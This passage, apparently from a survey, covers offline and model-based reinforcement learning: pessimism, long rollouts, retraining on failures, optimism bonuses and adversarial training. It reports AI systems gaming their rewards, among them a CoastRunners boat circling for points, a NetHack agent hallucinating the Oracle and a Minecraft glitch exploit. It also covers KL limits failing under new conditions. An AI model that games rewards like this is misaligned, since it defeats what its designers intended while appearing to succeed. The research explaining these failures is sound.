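The average is over an ensemble of 100 models. The earlier example with two slot machines shows how much this can gain. Suppose the familiar machine gives 1 point half the time, the player has 100 plays, and the models' estimates of the unseen machine's chance of giving a point are spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

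A pessimistic planner, which never leaves the familiar machine, earns 50 points on average. A planner that averages over the models does no better if its policy has no memory, because the unseen machine also pays half the time on average. The advantage comes from being able to try a machine and then switch based on the results.

A simple rule shows the size of the advantage. The player tries the unseen machine ten times, stays with it if it pays at least six times, and otherwise returns to the familiar one. The table gives the average total for each of the five payout rates that Ni and colleagues used in their test.

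| Unseen machine's payout rate | Always play the familiar machine | Try the unseen machine first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 45.1 |
| 30% | 50 | 47.1 |
| 55% | 50 | 52.8 |
| 70% | 50 | 67.3 |
| 99% | 50 | 99.0 |

Trying the machine loses at most about 5 points and can gain 49. If every payout rate is equally likely, the rule averages about 60 points.

Averaging also has theoretical support. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) proved that under standard regularity conditions the loss of such a Bayesian method shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded transitions, so four times as much data halves the loss. No method can improve on that rate in the worst case. Ni and colleagues object that the proof in its present form needs data that cover the behaviour of every policy, which offline datasets rarely do.

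### Long rollouts without a penalty

Value overestimation returns in the move from slot machines to robots, because nothing now lowers the value of unfamiliar actions. Ni and colleagues use long rollouts to control it. Overestimating the value at the end of a k-step rollout by ε raises the estimate at the start by only γᵏε, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an error of 100 points at the end adds 95 points to the starting estimate after 5 steps, 53 after 64 steps and 0.6 after 512.

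The model has to stay accurate for that long, so NEUBAY includes two safeguards. The first is *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside the network to a fixed size. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so errors cannot grow explosively. Without it, predictions on one half-cheetah dataset diverged after about 10 steps.

NEUBAY's second precaution is to cut off a rollout when the models disagree more than they do on any recorded transition. It then uses the estimated value of the last state, so unlike MOReL it does not assume that the unknown is bad.

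Ni and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time. They shortened rollouts by setting a stricter cut-off, at the level of disagreement that 90% of the recorded transitions stay below. The table gives average scores, and its last two rows exclude a few tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero.

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Shorter rollouts | No memory | Strong penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 22.5 | 75.8 | 57.4 |
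| NeoRL robots (9) | 64.7 | 16.7 | 66.8 | 42.5 |
| Handling objects (3) | 42.2 | 1.9 | 36.4 | 34.1 |
| Mazes (4) | 43.2 | 32.7 | 1.3 | 12.0 |

Outside the mazes, shortening the rollouts did far more damage than removing the memory. With shorter rollouts, the estimated values rose far above the policies' actual returns, which supports Sims and colleagues' view that short rollouts cause much of the overestimation in offline learning. Because removing the memory mattered much less, most of the benchmark results provide little evidence about the advantage in the slot-machine example, which depends entirely on memory.

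### Where pessimism still wins

NEUBAY was among the best methods on 13 of the 33 datasets, and only three of its seven records were statistically significant. The results depended strongly on the data:

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Poor behaviour | 11 | 5 |
| Fair behaviour, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Fair behaviour, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

The best pessimistic method averaged higher than NEUBAY on every group of tasks. The gap was small on the D4RL robots (83.6 against 80.1) and larger on the NeoRL robots (73.3 against 64.7), whose data are narrower. In the mazes, the best pessimistic method that used a model averaged 64.9, and NEUBAY averaged 28.8.

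Adding a penalty to NEUBAY helped on some datasets. On a hopper dataset from a partly trained policy, the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8. But each dataset needed a different penalty, and heavy penalties lowered the score on six of eight datasets with poor behaviour. In the mazes, every penalty hurt performance, so the success of pessimistic methods there must depend on more than penalising disagreement.

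Long rollouts and pessimism can also work together. Ni and colleagues point to ADM-v2, a 2026 method that runs its model for whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps and penalises uncertainty. It did well on the standard benchmarks. Its long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong, but very long ones could lower the score when the penalty was light.

All these comparisons share a weakness. Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, as is common in this research. Fellows and colleagues object that such trials defeat the purpose of offline learning and often go unreported. Their Bayesian method chooses its settings from the data alone and uses a policy's median return across an ensemble of models to predict how well the policy will do. On standard simulated robots, its average prediction error was less than a quarter of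 that of an earlier evaluation method. They concede that methods tailored to the benchmarks can score higher.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found another reason to doubt what the benchmark scores measure. They trained offline methods on standard datasets after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. On several hopper datasets, the resulting policies often performed much better than the policies that had collected the data. In a few cases they beat policies trained on the true rewards.

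Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five methods. They attribute the results to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. A pessimistic method avoids whatever the data do not cover, which gives it an incentive to stay within the data for as long as possible. They call this incentive a *survival instinct*. In the hopper data, recording stops when the robot falls, so the only way to stay within the data for long is to keep hopping.

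Suppose the coffee robot's log stops whenever the coffee spills, and someone has set every recorded reward to zero. A pessimistic planner assumes a reward of −1 for each step beyond the data. With γ = 0.99, keeping the coffee in the cup forever is worth 0, while spilling it after 20 steps is worth about −82. The planner therefore learns to carry the cup carefully, although no recorded reward penalized spills. If each careful step has a reward of −0.1 instead, careful carrying is worth −10 and the same spill about −84, so the planner still prefers to be careful.

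Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic method roughly maximises whatever reward it receives while staying within the data. The reward therefore hardly matters if all behaviour that stays within the data is good. Their proof also covers MOPO and MOReL, although the five methods they trained do not plan with a learned model.

The effect disappears when the data lack this helpful bias. Half-cheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps however badly the robot runs, and policies trained there on wrong rewards mostly did no better than copying the data. Wrong rewards also worked less well on hopper and walker data collected from many different policies, which contain both good and bad ways to keep going. So more varied data can hurt if the reward is unreliable.

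A high score on the hopper may therefore come from staying within well-chosen data rather than from correcting for errors in a model or a value function. Li and colleagues suggest also training every method on wrong rewards, to see how much of its score depends on the reward. The bias can also keep a pessimistic planner reckless, even with the right reward, if the log contains mostly reckless crossings.

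### When a bad trial is unacceptable

The survival instinct also supports the strongest argument for pessimism. Li and colleagues proved that if the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic method will very probably stay safe, even without being given any information about the dangers it is avoiding. In a preliminary test on simulated safety tasks, they deleted every unsafe transition and trained ordinary offline methods on the rest. These methods performed about as well as the best specialised ones, except on one family of tasks where the robot moves in circles.

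A method that tries unfamiliar actions offers no such protection. Suppose the coffee robot has 100 crossings left. Each earns 10 points by the familiar route and would earn 14 by a shortcut, but the first attempt at the shortcut may wreck the robot. A planner that maximises average return would take the shortcut if the chance of a wreck were below about 29%. If a wreck also carried a penalty of 10,000 points, perhaps because someone might get hurt, the limit would fall to 3.5%.

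Averaging therefore produces caution only if the designers weight the damage suitably and the models give it roughly the right probability. A pessimistic planner needs less information. If the models disagree about the shortcut, a large enough penalty keeps the robot on the familiar route, even if none of them predicts the wreck. (Neither approach helps if all the models wrongly predict that the shortcut is safe.) This seems the best reason to keep pessimism where a single failure could injure someone. Ni and colleagues themselves advise putting penalties back into NEUBAY in such settings.

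The dispute has since shifted towards what happens after training. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that pessimism has another disadvantage if the system will keep learning once it is in use. If training leaves a good action with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the system will need about 10,000 opportunities to try it once, so it may never discover that the action is good.

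They accept that some pessimism may still be necessary and that value overestimation returns when designers relax it. They also propose evaluating each method over several consecutive episodes, so that a policy gets credit for improving, which existing benchmarks rarely do. The standard robot benchmarks also don't measure the harm that worries defenders of pessimism, since a simulated robot that falls loses only the rest of one episode.

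## Correcting the model where it is exploited

Pessimism keeps a planner away from the model's errors but doesn't correct them. A planner that exploits its model is already good at finding errors, so researchers can instead run the exploiting behaviour in the real environment, record what happens and retrain the model on that data.

### Retraining on the planner's own failures

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) gave a guarantee for this loop, known as DAgger. Either the loop finds good policies, or no model of the chosen type fits all the collected data well, in which case the designers need a better type of model.

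The regret bound limits the loss to e(p̂) − e(p\*), the model's error for the chosen plan minus its error for the best one. Online, running p̂ yields data on the transitions that produced e(p̂), so retraining tends to shrink an overestimate there. But it yields no data on p\*, and if the model underrates p\*, the robot may never try it. Ross and Bagnell therefore take half of the data from separate exploration. If that share were small, a model that cannot fit everything might fit the policy's data at the expense of the exploration data.

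Each correction requires a real failure. In the earlier example with 1,000 crossings, about two of the ten sprints have a higher predicted return than every familiar crossing. If each trial corrects the prediction for only one sprint, the robot makes about two bad crossings before it settles on a familiar one. With 10,000 crossings, it makes about 21. A network that generalises from one failed sprint to similar ones would need fewer failures. These failures are acceptable if the robot only spills coffee, but not if it could fall down the stairs. *RENEW* gives near-failures in driving as an example of data that engineers cannot easily collect.

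### The box that jumped into a robot's hand

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, used this loop on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot that had to grasp a box by its soft handle and lift it off a table. They trained the policy entirely inside a video model, which had first learned from 16.5 hours of the real robot's unstructured play.

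The policy learned to lift the box in ways that worked only in the model. In one, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed some distance away and the box slid towards it.

The researchers ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, then retrained the video model on the play data and everything they had collected since. They did this seven times. Each round added between 0.19 and 1.00 hours of data, for a total of 4.4 hours, or about a fifth of the final dataset.

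The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 real trials. A policy trained to imitate 231 human demonstrations succeeded in 7, which is too small a difference to show that either is better. A policy trained in the same video model with PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, succeeded only once, so correcting the model is evidently not enough if the learning algorithm uses it poorly.

The case shows that the loop is practical on a complicated robot, but it's weak evidence of how much the corrections helped. Amigo and colleagues show images of rollouts in which the two exploits appear before retraining and not after, but they report no real trials of a policy trained in the uncorrected model. To find errors, they also had a person in a virtual-reality headset steer the robot inside the model, and they collected extra data wherever the model went wrong. These failures probably mattered little,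 since a hand that rises without the box does little damage.

*Learning from Failure* (2026) describes a similar loop on real robots. The loop retrains the dynamics model and a value model on successes and failures, then uses both models to turn the actions that caused failures into corrected examples for the policy.

### Which failures to record

When real failures are too expensive, designers can stage them in a physics simulator, as *ProWorld* (2026) does. *WorldGuide* (2026) combines crude mistakes, such as knocking an object over, with subtler ones, such as letting go slightly too early. The crude mistakes come from noisy controls and scripted errors in a simulator, and the subtler ones come from half-trained policies.

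Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found that the choice of failures matters a lot. They took successful demonstrations, altered the actions from some point onwards (for example, with a weaker grip or an early release), and executed the altered versions to see which ones failed. They then trained published robot world models further on the results. Before this training, one model rated 80% of 484 held-out failures as likely successes. Afterwards, the share was between 30% and 43% in four training runs.

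They also trained the model on either 140 of these altered demonstrations or 140 ordinary failures from a policy, keeping the rest of the training the same. The model predicts a value between 0 and 1 for each sequence of actions. After training on the altered demonstrations, its predictions were on average 0.124 higher for successful actions than for failing ones, compared with only 0.014 higher after training on the policy's failures. One likely reason is that an altered demonstration starts exactly like a successful one, so only the changed action can explain the different outcome. However, the comparison favours the altered demonstrations because the test failures came from the same kinds of alteration.

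A model can also become less optimistic without becoming more accurate. On one group of tasks, the repaired model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99% of successes as failures. Xu and colleagues found no reliable improvement in control either. One of their models, which also chooses the robot's actions, opened a drawer in 28 of 30 attempts before a short round of training on failed grasps and in 17 of 30 afterward.

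*A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) provides better evidence that repairing a world model improves real behaviour. It compares policies trained in the original and repaired models, with 50 trials per policy in each of four real scenes and an operator who did not know which policy was running. The success rate rose from 46.0% to 76.5% after the repair. The largest gain, from 14% to 62%, was in a two-step task with a cup and a banana. The repair data came from a simulator, where the researchers could compare the outcomes of different actions, so collecting it required no failures on a real robot.

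### Deliberate optimism

Retraining on the planner's choices leaves underrated plans untested. Overrating all uncertain plans can fix this by leading the planner to try them. *R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) starts with a model in which every action in every state returns the maximum possible reward, and corrects it as observations come in. MOReL does the reverse, giving unknown steps the minimum reward. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that R-MAX attains near-optimal average reward in polynomial time.

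The regret bound explains why optimism works. If the model underrates no plan, e(p\*) is at least zero, so the regret is at most e(p̂), the shortfall the robot sees when it runs its chosen plan. Suppose the model predicts 14 points for a crossing. If the crossing earns 13.5, no other plan can be more than half a point better. If it earns 8, the robot has lost some reward but gained data that contradict the prediction.

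R-MAX tries out unknown actions one state at a time, which is hopeless for a robot with continuous joint angles. Later methods searched for the best policy in the most favourable model that the data allow, but that search is too expensive when the state has many variables. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, use a simpler rule. The planner works with the model's average prediction and maximises

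Σ [r(s, a) + λσ(s, a)],

where σ is the epistemic uncertainty. This is MOPO's penalised reward with the sign reversed, and the guarantee is reversed too. Sukhija and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a large enough bonus makes the predicted return an upper bound on the true return for every policy.

They also proved that the total regret over N episodes grows at most in proportion to Γ^(3/2)√N, where Γ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn. For many smooth functions, Γ grows very slowly with N, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, but those from neural ensembles often are not. A radio-controlled car using the method learned a difficult parking manoeuvre in 20 real trials, beating a leading method without such a bonus.

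The bonus has to depend on epistemic uncertainty. If it rewarded anything unpredictable, the coffee robot could earn it forever by sloshing the coffee. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a class of such bonuses falls to zero once the system's uncertainty about the dynamics and rewards is low enough.

Optimism is risky because it sends the robot to the places it knows least about, including the stairs, and the rule makes no distinction between an uninformative spill and a fall that wrecks the robot.

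### Optimistic in reality, cautious in imagination

A bonus for uncertainty makes sense only in the real environment, where new data can correct the model. In an imagined rollout, it would train the policy on the model's least reliable predictions. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the same uncertainty estimate as a bonus when exploring the real environment and as a penalty in imagined rollouts.

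At each step, the policy proposes a few actions, typically five. The method runs the model forward about five steps from each one and picks the action with the highest

Σ [r(s, a) + αu(s, a)],

where u is the disagreement within an ensemble. When the robot acts in the real environment, α is positive, so it favours actions that promise both reward and new information. In the rollouts that train the policy, α is negative. The bonus affects only the choice of action. The policy itself trains on ordinary rewards, so it never learns to value uncertainty for its own sake.

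Wang and colleagues added this method to MBPO and raised its average performance by 16.9% on one set of simulated tasks and 32.8% on another. Adding it to DreamerV3, which learned from camera images, raised average performance by 9.6% and cut the data needed for learning by more than half.

They also tested each half of the method alone on four tasks. Optimistic exploration produced large gains on all of them. Cautious rollouts helped less, and sometimes hurt performance on tasks with camera images. On a task with rare rewards, one training run never produced an effective policy, perhaps because the cautious rollouts kept the policy away from states that were uncertain but rewarding. Using both halves together worked best. When a system can still collect data, correcting the model therefore seems to help more than avoiding its errors, at least in simulators, where failed experiments do no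 damage.

On the camera tasks, the model's prediction error was at first higher than that of ordinary DreamerV3, because exploration had given it more varied data to learn from. Its error later fell well below DreamerV3's, but a designer who judged the method by early prediction error would have rejected it.

### Training a model on its own flawed predictions

Real data cannot correct every error that matters in planning, because a rollout can contain states that never occur in reality. *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (Talvitie, 2014) illustrates this with Mini-Golf, a game on a grid of 20 × 3 black and white pixels. The player decides when to hit a ball, which knocks down a wall, bounces back, and then crosses a pit if a sliding cover is in the right place.

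The model predicts each pixel from the pixels around it, but this neighbourhood is slightly too small to show whether the ball is about to bounce off a wall, so the model occasionally draws a stray black pixel beside the ball. No real frame looks like that, so the model has never learned what should come next. It makes further errors around the stray pixel, and soon the whole picture becomes noise. A planner using this model did no better than one that chose actions at random.

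Talvitie's remedy, *hallucinated replay*, changes the training examples:

1. Pick a recorded sequence of frames.
2. Replace one of the recent frames with the model's own prediction of it, errors included.
3. Train the model to predict the true next frame from this flawed input.

The model still drew stray pixels, but it learned that a lone black pixel should turn white again. Planning became nearly perfect, although the model's one-step predictions were no more accurate than before. In another version of the game, a display showed the score at the end. A model trained only on real frames learned to predict the reward from the display. This is reliable in real frames but unreliable in rollouts, because the model draws the display badly. A model trained with hallucinated replay learned to use the ball's position instead.

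Hallucinated replay addresses compounding error more than exploitation. Mini-Golf offers only two actions at a time, and the planner failed there because its rollouts were meaningless. There was no sign that it chose a plan because the model overrated it. Hallucinated replay also did not help when the model could learn the game perfectly.

A more serious limit is that the method assumes a deterministic world. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) gives the example of a coin that lands once and then stays as it fell. If the real coin lands heads and a perfect model happens to predict tails, hallucinated replay wrongly trains the model to predict that a coin showing tails will show heads at the next step.

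For deterministic environments, the 2017 paper proves that the error on such flawed inputs gives a tighter bound on the error in predicted return than one-step error. The proof requires a rollout policy whose actions don't depend on the state. The paper also builds the method into the DAgger loop, so the model trains on its own mistakes along the paths the planner currently selects.

### Training against small, harmful changes

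*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a simulated maze, a gradient-based planner steadily reduced its predicted distance to the goal while the real distance barely improved. A sampling planner using the same model showed practically no such gap between predicted and real progress. Earlier comparisons had found little difference between the two kinds of planner, so this is some of the clearest evidence that gradient-based search exploits model errors more than sampling does, though it comes from one task.

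They tried two remedies on DINO-WM, one of the image-based models described earlier. The first was the DAgger loop, with a simulator supplying the true outcome of each plan. The second, *adversarial training*, needs no new data. For each recorded transition, an optimizer looks for the small changes to the state code z and the action a that most increase the model's error, and training then reduces that error:

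minimise over models f the average of max ‖f(z + δ₁, a + δ₂) − z′‖².

The maximum is over all changes δ₁ and δ₂ up to a set size, and z′ is the recorded next state. This adversary changes the model's inputs, whereas RAMBO's changes the model itself to lower the policy's return. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After retraining on its own plans | After adversarial training | Sampling planner, original model |
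|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |

Retraining on the planner's own failures made no difference on two of the three tasks, even though the simulator supplied perfect corrections. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data was not the main problem. The predicted distance to the goal varied erratically with small changes in the actions, which created many false optima where the planner could get stuck. Retraining left the predicted distance about as erratic as before, while adversarial training made it smoother and brought it closer to the real distance. After adversarial training, the gradient planner matched or beat the sampling planner in about a tenth of the time.

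The formula suggests that adversarial training makes the model less sensitive to tiny changes in an action, but not strictly more accurate. It trains the model to predict the recorded outcome even for a slightly different action, which would really have had a slightly different outcome. A planner then has less to gain from tiny changes. This could hurt performance where such changes matter, such as when a gripper only just catches the edge of a mug. Changes that were too large did reduce performance, and the researchers have not yet tried the method on a physical robot.

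### Asking which rollout looks real

*RENEW* uses human judgements to repair a model without running anything in the real world. A labeller sees two imagined rollouts and picks the more realistic one. The labeller doesn't need experience controlling robots to see, for example, that a box should not teleport.

People who compare two rollouts to correct a model need to judge which is more realistic. If asked which solves a maze better, they might well pick one that goes through a wall because it arrives sooner, and their answer would reward the exploit.

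The loss turns each answer into a correction. Write ℓ for the log-probability that the model f gives to a rollout:

ℓ = Σ log f(s′ | s, a).

The model's implied probability that a person will prefer rollout A to rollout B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A))),

and training minimises −log P for the choices people make. Language-model developers use the same formula to learn from human preferences, but with a reward score in place of ℓ.

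Suppose the model gives a 60% chance that a robot walking into a wall will pass through it and a 30% chance that it will stop. For single steps, the formula reduces to a ratio of probabilities, so the predicted probability that a person will prefer the stop is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or one third. If the person picks the stop, the loss is 1.10. If training then changes the probabilities to 10% for passing through and 80% for stopping, the loss falls to 0.12.

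*RENEW* concentrates its questions where three models disagree most, then retrains and measures the disagreement again. The main test used maze models, each pretrained on 500 transitions and then repaired with 1,600 labels. The table shows the percentage of transitions predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Maze size | Before repair | Questions chosen at random | Questions chosen by disagreement |
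|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

Choosing the questions clearly helped in the two smaller mazes, but the advantage in the larger ones was within the margin of error. The label budget was also generous for small mazes. A 10 × 10 maze with four possible moves has at most 400 transitions, so the budget allowed at least four labels for each.

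Learning a model from scratch this way takes far more labels than repairing one. With randomly chosen questions, it took about a million labels to match or beat the accuracy that ordinary training achieved with 1,000 real transitions, because a label only indicates which of two predictions is better, while a recorded transition contains the entire correct answer. At five seconds per comparison, a person would need about 1,400 hours to provide a million labels and just over two hours to provide the 1,600 used for a repair.

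A program supplied all of these labels by comparing each prediction with the true next state and picking the closer one, so the experiments show what preferences could achieve if the labeller were never wrong. On two tasks with continuous motion, choosing questions by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random when each question compared just two predictions. The two predictions in those tasks tend to be nearly identical, so people would also find them hard to compare.

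The experiments measured prediction error and uncertainty but did not run a planner in the repaired models, so they did not test whether the repairs reduce exploitation. An accuracy of 94.9% in a 20 × 20 maze could leave as many as 80 wrong transitions, and a planner can exploit even one if it lets a path pass through a wall.

Some exploits also look realistic. A person would immediately reject a teleporting box, but might well accept the false grasps in the robot videos described earlier.

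## What the finding shows about optimizers in general

A planner ranks plans only by predicted return, so it can't distinguish a plan that works from one that merely seems to work, or a plan its designers intended from one they would reject. A more accurate model rules out plans that rest on false predictions. The planner can still choose plans that earn the reward in ways nobody intended, and it may find some that a less accurate model had underrated.

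The coffee robot's reward has this kind of loophole. The robot earns one point whenever the cup gets closer to the table and loses fifty for a spill, so it can step back and forth and collect a point each time it steps toward the table. Suppose it has 100 steps, all points count equally, and the planner compares three plans.

| Plan | Does the coffee arrive? | Points in reality | Points predicted by a poor model | Points predicted by an accurate model |
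|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk around the chair | yes | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Push against the chair | no | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Step back and forth | no | 50 | −20 | 50 |

The poor model wrongly predicts that the cup will keep creeping forward if the robot pushes against the chair, and that changing direction will spill the coffee. The robot therefore pushes against the chair, gets stuck, and earns 20 points instead of the predicted 70, a gap that anyone comparing the two numbers would notice. Once new data have corrected both errors, the robot steps back and forth. It earns exactly the 50 points that the model predicted but never delivers the coffee.

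The regret bound extends to this case. Write D(p) for what a plan is worth to the designers, m(p) for the amount by which the stated reward overrates it, and e(p) for the model's error, as before. The predicted return is then

Ĵ(p) = D(p) + m(p) + e(p).

The planner compares only these sums. If p̂ is the plan it chooses and p\* is now the plan the designers would most like, the same rearrangement as before gives

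D(p\*) − D(p̂) ≤ [m(p̂) + e(p̂)] − [m(p\*) + e(p\*)].

A perfect model makes e zero for every plan and leaves m unchanged. The formula assumes that the designers' wishes can be measured on the same scale as the points, which is a considerable simplification. But it shows why the usual test for exploitation, which compares predicted and true return, can't find a mistake in the reward. Both returns contain m, so the difference between them is only e.

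### Wrong models and wrong rewards

A system is *reward hacking* when it earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The AI system steered its boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the system scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

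The collection separates flawed rewards from flawed environments, and places the Doom controllers that exploited their learned model in the second group. Some cases could fit either group. In one experiment with the strategy game StarCraft II, the trained units left the area where the learning system controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well for them. The researchers fixed this by changing the rules at the boundary, so the case counts as a flawed environment. Dharna and colleagues say it would have counted as reward hacking if the researchers had added a penalty instead.

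*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives this relationship a precise form. It defines reward hacking the same way as model exploitation, with two rewards in place of two models: two policies exist that the stated reward and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Its theorem that wrong models almost always reverse some pair of policies covers wrong rewards as well. It also proves that every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking:

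1. Take two policies that the wrong model ranks in the wrong order.
2. For each combination of state and action, work out how often each policy really visits it, counting later visits for less.
3. Define a new reward that pays, at each combination, the worse policy's count minus the better policy's count.

With this wrong reward, the worse policy has the higher return under the true dynamics. The difference in return equals the sum of the squared differences between the counts, which is always positive. The planner would therefore make the same mistake with a perfect model and this reward.

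The result is weaker than it sounds, because the new reward depends only on the true dynamics and the two policies, not on the wrong model. The construction reproduces one reversed pair of policies, but not necessarily the model's other errors.

The reverse does not hold, as an example with two actions shows. Suppose a robot has a left and a right button. The true reward is one point for each press of the left button, and the stated reward is one point for each press of the right. With γ = 0.9, always pressing left is really worth 10 points and always pressing right is worth nothing, while the stated reward has it the other way round. No error in a world model could reverse these two policies under the true reward, because neither the reward nor the policies depend on the state. Predictions about the next state are irrelevant. (The example needs policies that ignore the state. If a policy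 pressed left in the kitchen and right in the hall, a wrong prediction about which room comes next could change its predicted return.)

A plan that exploits errors in a world model fails in reality, but a plan that exploits a wrong reward under an accurate model does earn that reward. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) draw this contrast in the introduction to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They call it annoying when a policy exploits errors in a simulator, because it then earns little reward in the real world. They call it insidious when systems that choose links on social media succeed in getting more clicks but also affect people in ways nobody intended.

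Reward hacking can occur without a model. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary search configured a physical circuit that was supposed to oscillate 25,000 times a second. The researchers had left out the capacitors that such a circuit normally needs. The search produced a radio receiver, which picked up signals from nearby computers and earned a nearly perfect score. The fault was in the scoring, which rewarded any signal that looked stable for two thousandths of a second. Prediction errors played no part, because every candidate ran on real hardware.

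An inaccurate model can even keep a planner from exploiting a wrong reward, as it did when the poor model underrated stepping back and forth. Designers who improve the model without checking the reward may therefore replace a noticeable failure with one they would miss.

### How far the inference reaches

The argument applies to systems that search. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possible plans, policies or actions according to some objective. A planner that searches at every step fits this definition. A policy trained inside a model may not fit it, but its training procedure did search and could have selected a policy that exploits the same errors. The argument largely does not apply to a system that only imitates recorded behaviour.

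Online retraining often corrects a model's errors, so model exploitation can look like simple incompetence that goes away with more training. But retraining corrects a model only when its predictions differ from what happens. The model correctly predicts that the robot will earn 50 points by stepping back and forth, so retraining reinforces that plan. Only someone who notices that the coffee hasn't arrived can correct it, by changing the reward.

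Most of the evidence also comes from small control tasks, so we have reason to distrust any extrapolation of the effect's size. Even on those tasks, more search sometimes did little harm, and some methods without a penalty for uncertainty worked well. The structure of the objective does carry over to larger systems, because a larger planner that ranks plans by predicted return still ignores everything else. How much harm this does depends on how accurate the model is, how good the reward is, and which plans the search can reach.

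There is some evidence that stronger search finds loopholes that weaker search missed. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task is to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Researchers used a language model's judgements of what looks like progress to guide a learning system, which then succeeded in 40% of attempts, more than any earlier method. The system had learned to stay on the first level and eat a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other characters, until one looked like the Oracle and the reward function counted this as success. Earlier methods had never found this loophole, and the researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had made the search more powerful. But Dharna and colleagues selected their cases for being surprising, so the collection shows that such failures happen in many kinds of system, but not how often.

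A third doubt is whether the finding applies to planners tied to human data. Learned policies that propose plans do restrain a search, as the experiments with MuZero and the simulated Ant showed, and people rarely step back and forth with a cup of coffee, so a policy learned from them would rarely propose it. But a Minecraft system that first learned from a huge collection of videos of human players still found an exploit once it trained on rewards. A glitch can make an item appear in the player's inventory without the player crafting it, and the reward function counted the item even though the player couldn't use it. A version trained only on the first few minutes of games, when people reliably make basic tools, did not exploit the glitch. The researchers thought its stronger habits had protected it. Human data can therefore help if it firmly establishes the right behaviour in the situation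 where the loophole appears.

Cohen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect trouble in new situations. Developers of language models often limit how far reward training can move a model from a *base model* that imitates people. They measure this distance by *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of how many times more likely the new model's behaviour is under the new model than under the base model. Suppose the base model imitates an operator who has never worked during a power cut. The training data don't show how the operator would behave in the dark, so a careful imitator gives some probability to every simple pattern of behaviour, including ones the operator would never choose. A system that maximises reward can wait for the first power cut and then switch to such a pattern. The switch uses up some of the permitted distance, but continuing the pattern uses up almost no more.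 Cohen and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealized imitator. More data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

One experiment tested part of the idea with Mixtral, a language model that was close to the best at the time. Mixtral wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and a trained copy wrote the teacher's. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and the teacher was trained to raise that score. An empty reply received a neutral 0.5. With a total KL limit of 20 for the conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, so the student said nothing either. With a limit of 10, this happened only some of the time. Even a limit of 10 allows behaviour that the base model would produce once in about 22,000 conversations to become nearly certain.

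Another language model compared the conversations and preferred the untrained teacher 85% of the time at the limit of 10 and 89% at the limit of 20. The experiment had only a few training runs, Mixtral is not the ideal imitator in the theorem, and an unhelpfully silent teacher is far from a catastrophe. Still, the result shows that staying close to a model of human behaviour does not ensure human-like behaviour.

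These findings don't show that an AI system has harmful goals or seeks power. Evolution kept the Doom controllers that scored well, and they had no wish to deceive anyone. Dharna and colleagues similarly explain that systems collected easy points in NetHack without making progress because nothing had told them this was undesirable. An argument that a planner would seize control of its surroundings needs further premises, such as that doing so would raise the reward, that the planner's actions allow it, and that its model predicts the result correctly. Experiments on model exploitation don't supply such premises, and Cohen and colleagues cite separate work for them.

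### Stopping short of the best plan

If choosing the highest-scoring plan causes the trouble, a designer might have the system choose a merely good one. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies what happens as a system optimises a wrong reward harder. It represents the stated and true rewards as directions and measures the angle between them. If the angle is below 90 degrees, raising the stated return almost always raises the true return at first. With stronger optimisation, the true return may start to fall. Tests with a weak search can therefore show improvement without revealing a later fall.

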